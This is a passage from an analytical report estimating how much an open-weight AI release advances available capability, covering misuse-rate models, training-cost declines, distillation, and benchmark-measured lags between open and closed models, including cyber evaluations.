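|---|---|---|
| no such release expected | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.37 |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 months | 4 | 0.02 |

Setting a near-zero rate for opportunistic misusers therefore means assuming that nobody else will publish an equal model soon, or that these people couldn't use one. The defenders' rate involves a similar assumption. If defenders can use whatever a rival publishes, their total rate of 0.70 must be at least *g*, so the average wait for an equal open release must be at least 17 months. Anyone who expects an average wait of six months or less has to raise all three rates, and the release then adds at most 0.14 to any group after a year (with *q* = 1).

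Shevlane and Dafoe would object to including rivals' publications in the calculation. They list "someone else will publish it" as a form of counterfactual possession, but say that researchers should leave it out and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They do count an attacker's ability to build the model independently, which belongs in *p*. In the GPT-2 dispute, two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Following Shevlane and Dafoe's advice means setting *g* to zero, which makes the near-zero rate for opportunistic misusers a reasonable choice. That is suitable for choosing a common policy, but the advance from a single release depends on the actual *g*.

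### Constant rates and all-or-nothing access

A constant rate means that someone who has waited two years is no more likely to find a substitute next month than someone who has just started. This is hard to believe when training costs are falling and rivals are preparing models. The shape of the distribution matters even if the average is right. Suppose adversaries were certain to obtain a substitute at 12.6 months, for example because a rival has committed to a date. The average wait would be the same as in Commey's baseline, but after one year the release would add the full 1.00 instead of 0.39, and a month later it would add nothing. Commey suggests extending the model to distributions whose rates change over time.

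The model's assumption that actors are independent matters less for the gains than for the ranking of policies. The formula for each group's gain uses only that group's own waiting time, so it still holds when a shared event, such as a rival's release, affects several groups. The welfare score used to rank policies depends on how often adversaries have the capability while defenders lack it, and shared events make this rarer than the model assumes.

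In the model, an actor also either has an adequate substitute or has none, whereas Solaiman and colleagues treat accessibility as a matter of degree. If an existing open model already provides 60% of the capability, a new release can add only the remaining 40%, and the defenders' gain after a year falls from 0.50 to 0.20. A lack of hardware or skill can also delay use after publication. Commey tests delays of up to nine months and finds that open release becomes less attractive when defenders need longer than adversaries to start using the same weights.

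Nobody has measured the rates. Commey calls the values illustrative and lists six missing quantities, including how long adversaries and defenders each take to obtain a substitute. The evidence on defenders is mostly anecdotal. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial hosted models, but the models' safeguards rejected requests containing real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They did not have to wait long for this substitute because Z.ai had already published it.

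The uncertainty is large enough to reverse the main comparison. If the adversaries' true rate is twice Commey's figure, a release adds 0.15 to them after a year instead of 0.39. If it is half Commey's figure, the release adds 0.62, more than the 0.50 it adds to defenders.

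## What falling training costs say about when others could match a release

People who cannot download a model may still get an equally capable one if another developer trains it. Commey's model includes a rate for such routes but does not estimate it. Training costs offer a partial estimate. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, and chips are getting cheaper, so smaller companies can later afford to train a model that only one company could afford at first. If the cost falls at a steady rate, we can calculate the earliest date on which a developer with a given budget could train an equally capable model.

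### The calculation

Suppose a model costs *C* to train, and the cost of reaching its capability falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years an equal model costs *C*/*g*^*t*. A developer with a budget of *B* can afford it once the cost has fallen to *B*:

$$\frac{C}{g^{t}} = B \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}$$

Only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters, so both can be in dollars or in computing operations. A tenfold gap is realistic for a company well behind the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, combined.

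| Cost gap *C*/*B* | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 31 months | 20 months | 13 months |

These rates include only savings in computation. If the gap is in dollars, cheaper hardware shortens the wait further. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 1.5 times a year. Multiplying *g* by 1.5 cuts the waits for a tenfold gap to about 18, 13, 9 and 6 months. This correction applies less to Chinese companies, because US export controls can stop them from buying chips they could pay for.

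### Estimates of how fast the cost falls

According to most published estimates of algorithmic efficiency, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The lowest of the four rates in the table comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and co-authors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

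Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, obtained a rate of about 6. They put 179 models on one capability scale, using the method behind the ECI, and assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training computation *F*:

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is how much capability extra computation adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the same capability needs exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computation. Estimating *k* required models that differed in size but not in training recipe, and enough data was found for only three families: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the computation needed for the same capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

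The result is sensitive to *k*. The Llama and Llama 2 families give rates of 5 and 4 on their own, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. The confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50. At a rate of 1 the cost never falls, so a poorer developer would never catch up through falling costs alone.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a series of scores on a composite of ten benchmarks, Scher listed the models that had reached the score with less training computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line through their computation and release dates. The median slope was a 16-fold fall per year in the computation needed to reach a given score, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold.

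This method relies on few models, so unusual ones can distort it. At one score, the fitted line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less computation, and the fitted rate is a 30,000-fold fall in required computation per year. Scher doesn't take such figures literally. His overall estimate is a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

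Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of computation, were driving the result. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and partly because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, need less training computation but use more each time they run. But when both men forecast how much less computation would be needed to match a particular DeepSeek model a year after its release, Scher said about 20 times less and Shah about 13. At those rates, a tenfold gap in computation would close in about 9 months by Scher's forecast and 11 by Shah's.

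Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newer review of these estimates by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That is well above Ho's 2024 figure, although he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that one of his own papers treats all laboratories as equally efficient at any given time. Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

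| Estimate | Central rate per year | Stated range | Wait for a tenfold gap | Wait across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, range from updated data | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 25 months | 7 to 68 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 15 months | 7 months to never |
| Epoch AI's newer best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 12 months | 7 to 40 months |
| Scher's overall view | 20 | 2 to 200 | 9 months | 5 to 40 months |

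The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their data produce low, middling and high rates depending on the question. Techniques shared across the field made computation 7.5 times more effective between the early and late parts of the period, or roughly 3.5 times a year. The computation used to train the smallest model that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among ten major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Over the 26 months from January 2023, those falls average about 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

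Matching a release takes only one capable developer, so the rate for the most efficient developers matters more than the average. That rate may not apply to a frontier-class release, because a score of 15% was already within reach in January 2023, and a tiny model can do well on one test and poorly on everything else. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of computation. A developer trying to match a frontier model soon after its release may therefore save little by using better methods.

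The formula also assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that progress has strongly favoured large runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 operations and a 26-fold advantage at 3×10^16. If other improvements behave like this, a developer with a tenth of the computation gets less from them and takes longer to match a release than the tables suggest. Gains from better training data, which Epoch AI thinks explain most of the measured progress, may depend less on scale.

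### Whose budget counts

A tenfold gap suits a comparison between a leading US laboratory and a typical open-weight developer, but not one among open-weight developers. In Epoch AI's table of models, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B were each trained with an estimated 4.2×10^24 to 4.9×10^24 operations. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI published in January 2026, took about 5.8×10^24.

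The largest of these runs was only 1.4 times the size of the smallest. If one of these companies had kept its model private, the cost formula implies that the others could have afforded an equal one within four months at *g* = 3 and about two months at *g* = 6. Cost therefore gives little reason to expect a long advance from an ordinary release by one of them. It gives more reason to expect one if a company with ten times the computation publishes a model near the frontier, because the waits are then 7 to 25 months.

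The calculation so far holds the follower's budget fixed. If the budget grows by a factor of *h* each year, the wait becomes ln(*C*/*B*)/ln(*gh*). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training computation for frontier language models at about 5 times a year. A developer that starts tenfold behind and whose budget grows that fast would match a given model after 10 months at *g* = 3 and 5 months at *g* = 60. The training runs of the open models listed above were about the same size in July 2025 and January 2026, so a fixed budget describes that period better.

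Epoch AI's table also allows a rough check of the formula. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0 on the ECI, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training computation is 6.6×10^25 operations. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and used about 11 times less training computation. For a gap of that size, the formula predicts a wait of 16 months at *g* = 6 and about 7 months at *g* = 60. Moonshot AI came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months.

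One pair of models can't establish a rate. OpenAI may have used less computation than Epoch AI guesses, or used it inefficiently, and Moonshot AI may have had help from other companies' models. The benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, raises this suspicion about the composite index that Scher used. Still, the example is a reason not to treat 15 months as the shortest plausible wait for a tenfold gap.

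### Why matching a model costs less than being first

Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed for a capability that someone has already reached. Catch-up progress is the relevant kind for estimating how far a release advances the capability anyone can obtain, because a rival only has to reproduce a known level.

A company that follows spends less partly because the leader has already paid for many of the experiments. Most of an AI company's computing budget goes to experiments, many of which fail, rather than to the final training run. Once one company has shown that a method works, others can pursue it without first finding out whether it is possible.

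Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Academics knew the main features of its design but not the details, and within seven months they built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close, scoring about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the computation. Similarly, several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, sometimes with several times less computation.

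Companies that copy a rival's methods still have to pay for research. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a company that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would have to get them working and then train a model with them, and the training alone might take three months.

### More developers at each level, and better models at the top

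*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The *access effect* is that reaching a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more developers can do it. The *performance effect* is that the same investment buys better performance over time, so the developers that spend the most can reach higher performance.

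In their model, performance *p* depends on investment *i* through two functions. Hardware prices, *f*ₕ, turn money into computation, and algorithms, *f*ₐ, turn computation into performance:

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Both functions improve every year, so a given level of performance takes less investment to reach (the access effect) and a given investment yields more performance (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access effect with the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

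The formula for *t* holds capability fixed, so it describes only the access effect. The performance effect explains how the public can obtain last year's best capability while the best companies stay ahead. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 points a year on their scale if computation stays constant, while the frontier rises by about 0.55. A developer with a fixed budget therefore reaches each old frontier level eventually, but falls further behind the newest models. Rivals can soon match a release even if the leading companies keep their lead.

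The lead matters less on tasks with a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognizing handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and further improvement hardly mattered. If a kind of misuse has a similar ceiling, a developer well behind the frontier could reach it, and defenders might gain little from having a better model.

Pilz and colleagues also describe an open-weight release as a way around the investment barrier, and it makes the greatest difference to small groups. A university laboratory with a thousandth of the original budget would wait 46 months at *g* = 6, or 20 months at *g* = 60, before it could train an equal model itself. Downloading the weights removes that wait. But so would an equal model published by any better-funded developer, so the 46 months are an estimate of how long the laboratory's own route would take, not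 of how much sooner the release made such a model available.

### Published methods, staff and distillation

Some knowledge reaches rivals through papers. DeepSeek has published techniques that other companies use. Leading US companies have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They argue that such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies.

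Epoch AI doubts that papers and staff movement can make up for a tenfold gap, because both also help the leaders. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, but others move from academia to the richest companies, which can also read their rivals' papers. Mertens and colleagues found that differences between companies persist. Some developers of small models got up to 61 times as much out of their computation as others, after allowing for model size and release date. A shared architecture therefore doesn't make developers equally efficient, and a formula with a single *g* for everyone doesn't account for that.

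Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the route most likely to help followers more than leaders. It works even if the stronger model is unpublished, because a paying customer of a hosted service can collect the model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

The evidence on how much computation distillation saves is patchy. Epoch AI compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The distilled versions needed several times less pre-training computation to reach the same scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The savings were smaller when a model had to do well across many tests. The Olmo 3 project, which used distillation among other methods, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth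 of the training text. Epoch AI treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation saved in the project.

Distillation also works less well as the student model shrinks. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The drop was smaller on MATH, where the smallest model scored 83.9% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3%.

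Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it. If distillation cuts the gap to about 3.3-fold, the wait at *g* = 6 falls from 15 months to 8, slightly less than the wait for the full gap at Scher's median rate. Applying a distillation discount to Scher's rate would count the same saving twice, because Scher's data include distilled models, which Ho and colleagues tried to exclude. Including them fits the question better, because real followers will use whatever stronger models are available.

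Lambert accepts that distillation helps but disputes that it explains Chinese companies' progress. Epoch AI cites his view that the data MiniMax may have collected from Claude, perhaps 100 billion fragments of text, could meaningfully improve a model after its main training run. He argues that strong reasoning requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error, so followers still have to build and pay for that. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's argument and not a measurement, puts more weight on distillation, saying that it shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong base model and a near-frontier one. It expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive but not to end it.

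How others can match a model depends on the access its developer gives. If the developer sells access, rivals can train on the model's answers and match it sooner. If it keeps the model internal or limits it to selected customers, they have to train on the answers of weaker models. If it publishes the weights, others can train on the released model's answers, so the holding time may understate the advance.

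### From an affordable model to a published one

A developer that could have afforded to train an equal model might instead have spent its computing budget on serving customers, a smaller and cheaper model, or a specialised one. It might also have waited and trained a better model, which would still have ended the release's advance, but later.

A company that trains a model doesn't have to publish it either. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. In spring 2026 it offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service. The model scored 149.1 on the ECI, slightly above the 148.2 of Kimi K2.5, which anyone could already download. Alibaba could evidently train a model of that level, but that didn't help people who needed the weights.

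A company's decision to release a model can also depend on what other companies release. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's example as a reason. Without DeepSeek's releases, Baidu might have been just as able to train ERNIE 4.5 but kept it private. Cost trends don't capture this influence, so calculations from Baidu's budget underestimate how much sooner DeepSeek's releases made AI capabilities available to everyone.

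## How far open models trail closed ones

Benchmark scores show when developers matched a model, whereas training costs only suggest when they could have. The gap is usually measured as a lag, the time open models take to match closed ones, and recent estimates range from about three months to about ten. Much of the variation comes from which tests evaluators choose and how they count the months.

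### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI published a general estimate in May 2026. It covers every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and uses the ECI:

1. For each day, take the open-weight model with the highest score among those already published.
2. Go back through the models that led the field on earlier dates, and find the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than that open model.
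3. Count the days since then. This is the lag for the day in question.
4. Average the lags over the whole period.

ECI scores are estimates, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance. Epoch AI accounts for this with a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and re-estimates every model's score from each set. It counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the sets, which is a generous standard because the open model can score lower in the other 95%.

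A simplified example uses a few scores from Epoch AI's table. On 1 May 2026, the best open model with a score was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. Suppose that only these closed models had led the field before it:

| Closed model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 |

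If catching up requires a higher score, Kimi K2.6 has caught up only with GPT-5, which led until 17 November, so the lag on 1 May is 165 days, or 5.4 months. If a statistical tie is enough and the bootstrap cannot distinguish Kimi K2.6 from GPT-5.2, which scores two points higher, the lag is counted from 4 February and is 86 days, a little under three months.

Epoch AI's average lag for the whole period is four months, or six if the open model's score must be strictly higher. The average gap in points was 8 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the gap in points suggests a lag longer than four months. The 5% rule probably explains much of the difference, because the gap in months treats near misses as ties, while the gap in points uses the best estimate of each score.

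In an earlier analysis, from October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of about three months since January 2023. The calculated lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), and the gap in scores was 7 points (0 to 14). Epoch AI used a different procedure then. It drew one line through the best scores of closed models over time and another through those of open models, and averaged the horizontal distance between them. It also accepted near ties, so it counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as catching up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. Because the procedure was different and the interval is so wide, the change from three months to four is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

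The gap has varied widely around both averages. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rated on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap stayed closed for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

### Counting from which model, and on which day

An open model's score usually falls between those of two closed models, so the evaluator has to decide which one to measure the lag from. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 writes that using the closed model just below overstates the lag, using the one just above understates it, and fitting smooth trend lines to the open and closed models' scores avoids the choice.

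In the example, Kimi K2.6's lag on 1 May is 8.8 months counting from GPT-5 and about 5.4 months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the figure Epoch AI's stricter rule gives. A straight line between the two closed models reaches Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 in late September 2025, for a lag of about seven months. Depending on the method, the same score can give a lag of anywhere from five to nine months. scaling01 prefers trend lines, but accepts that they hide sudden changes of pace and depend on the type of curve chosen.

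The lag also depends on when it is measured. Epoch AI averages it over every day, and it grows by a day each day until a more capable open model is released. AISI and CAISI usually compare an open model with closed models released before it and count the months between the two release dates. This gives the lag on the day the open model is released, when it is shortest.

### Public and private tests

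Epoch AI thinks its 2026 estimate may understate the gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and their questions may also end up in its training data by accident.

The estimated gap can depend heavily on which benchmarks are used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in April 2026, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks it had committed to in advance and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

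CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 therefore had about 3 times the odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds.

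The gap varies a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Public questions? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | no | 44% | 60% | 78% |
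| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | mostly not | 46% | 63% | 79% |

Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because the tests also differ in difficulty. All three models score at least 90% on the public science and mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher. The hacking challenges are public but hard, and DeepSeek V4 Pro trails badly on them too. An index with many easy public tests will make open models look closer to the frontier than one made of hard tests, even if nobody has trained on the answers.

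CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same pattern. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond (91.4% against 92.9%) but scored about half as high on PortBench (41.7% against 80.1%). Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which puts it six months behind.

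A wider comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach the same score, measured at a series of score levels on each benchmark.

Some of that difference may come from flaws in testing. Several of the "private" benchmarks are not fully private, and closed developers may have seen some of the material, which would inflate their models' scores. Evaluators also often run open models through hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there lowers the score. CAISI avoided this problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own cloud servers and first reproducing the developers' reported scores on a public test. It still found gaps of six to eight months, so hosting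 faults are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

### Cyber capability

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber capability is based on two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks in areas such as vulnerability research, reverse engineering and cryptography. A person with a general technical background could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest normally take ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text).

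GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty. AISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The closest closed models stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, places DeepSeek V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag five to eight and a half months.

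The second test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cyber tasks even when it came out.

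The lag is larger on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall for different reasons. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan.

AISI put the comparable gap for open models released between January and September 2025 at 6 to 10 months. It did not tune the newer open models for the tests, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate what they can do. But it warns that the narrower gap does not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen.

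The time open models take to match a closed model can be measured only after one has done so. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the model it equalled. No open model had yet matched Mythos Preview, so that lag was still growing and could end up longer than four months.

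Kimi K3 narrowed the gap on the same benchmark. Moonshot AI offered it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In a preliminary joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) scored it at 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

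Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the leading models achieved on about half of the 41 tasks. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. They based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, so that rating is less certain than those of other models.

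In October 2026, Epoch AI put the leading open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on a cyber version of the ECI. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, although the tests differ. A model six months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

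The gap is similar in at least one unrelated field. Open models trailed closed ones by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single set of benchmarks can't measure the gap between open and closed models over several years, because developers max out each test and move on. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each. Within an era, they scale the scores so that the best result on each benchmark is 100, average them, and measure how long an open model took to pass the first closed leader.

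In the first era, no open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B did in July 2024, well over a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo launched. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 passed it 8.5 months later. In the agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

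Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and the second agentic figure is well over half of 8.5 months. The choice of first model also affects the measured lag. Closed developers released models much faster in the agentic era, every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. An open model that took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era was therefore about two releases behind, while one that took 4.8 months in the agentic era was about three behind.

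Other evaluators disagree about the direction:

| Source | Capability | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general | 3.5 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| CAISI | general | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| AISI | cyber | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 4 to 7 months (April to June 2026) |
| Cloutier and colleagues | typical tasks of each era | 8.5 months (o1-preview) | 4.8 to 6 months (Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2) |

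CAISI's two figures describe consecutive models from different companies, so the difference may reflect one company's strength more than a trend. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, on both private and public tests.

The evidence that the gap is narrowing is strongest in cybersecurity, where AISI ran its own tests. For general capability, whether the gap is narrowing or widening depends on the benchmarks. Kimi K3 scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They suggest that developers can raise public scores by building training exercises that closely resemble the tests.

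### Models that closed developers hold back

The lag is measured between published or commercially available models, but closed developers often finish a model months before they offer it, and never offer some models at all. Epoch AI gives this as the other reason its estimate may be too low. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

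Open developers also take time to publish. If closed developers wait *d*₍c₎ months after training and open developers wait *d*₍o₎, the gap between the dates on which they finished equally capable models is

$$\text{lag} + d_c - d_o$$

If the published lag is 4 months, and a closed developer waits 3.7 months (114 days) to release a model while an open developer waits one month, the underlying gap is 6.7 months. Release delays are unlikely to explain why the lag has narrowed on some measures. If the two delays that Cloutier and colleagues give are typical, closed developers now wait less than they did in 2023, which would lengthen the published lag.

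Whether to make this correction depends on the purpose. Someone estimating how far open developers are behind the best research should include unreleased models. Someone asking how long defenders have to prepare should count from when the defenders get access, which may be before or after general release. The correction does not change when the public gets a capability, so it does not directly affect the advance.

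### From the lag to the advance

How far a release advances open capability depends on how far the next open developer is behind it, so the lag between open and closed models does not determine the advance. Suppose a closed model sets a new standard in month 0, three open developers would match it at the times below, and none of them affects the others' plans.

| Months in which open developers match the closed model | Lag | Advance of the first open release |
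|---|---|---|
| 6, 7 and 9 | 6 months | 1 month |
| 4, 7 and 9 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 4, 5 and 9 | 4 months | 1 month |
| 9, 10 and 10 | 9 months | 1 month |

Between the first row and the second, only the fastest open developer speeds up, by two months. The lag falls from six months to four, while the advance rises from one month to three. If one company accounts for most of the improvement, the narrower gap that AISI found in cyber capability could come with a larger advance from each release. If all the open developers sped up equally, the advance would stay about the same.

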